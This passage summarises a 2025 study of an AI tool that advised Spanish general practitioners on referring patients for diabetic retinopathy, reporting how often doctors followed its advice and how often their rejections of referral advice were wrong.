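*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from routine care, though not for a BagNet. A Spanish hospital gave its general practitioners a tool based on ordinary ResNet-34 networks. The tool recommends whether to refer a patient to an ophthalmologist and highlights lesions when it recommends referral for retinopathy. The team compared 19,828 patients screened before the tool was introduced with 22,962 screened afterwards.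 Three of the four doctors changed their referral decisions and became more sensitive to disease.

The doctors nearly always agreed when the tool advised against referral, but their agreement with its advice to refer ranged from 23.4% to 86.6%. An ophthalmologist reviewed a sample of the cases in which they had rejected advice to refer and judged that 93% of those patients should have been referred. Highlighting lesions evidently did not persuade every doctor, even when the tool was right. The doctors saw the recommendation and the highlighting together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.
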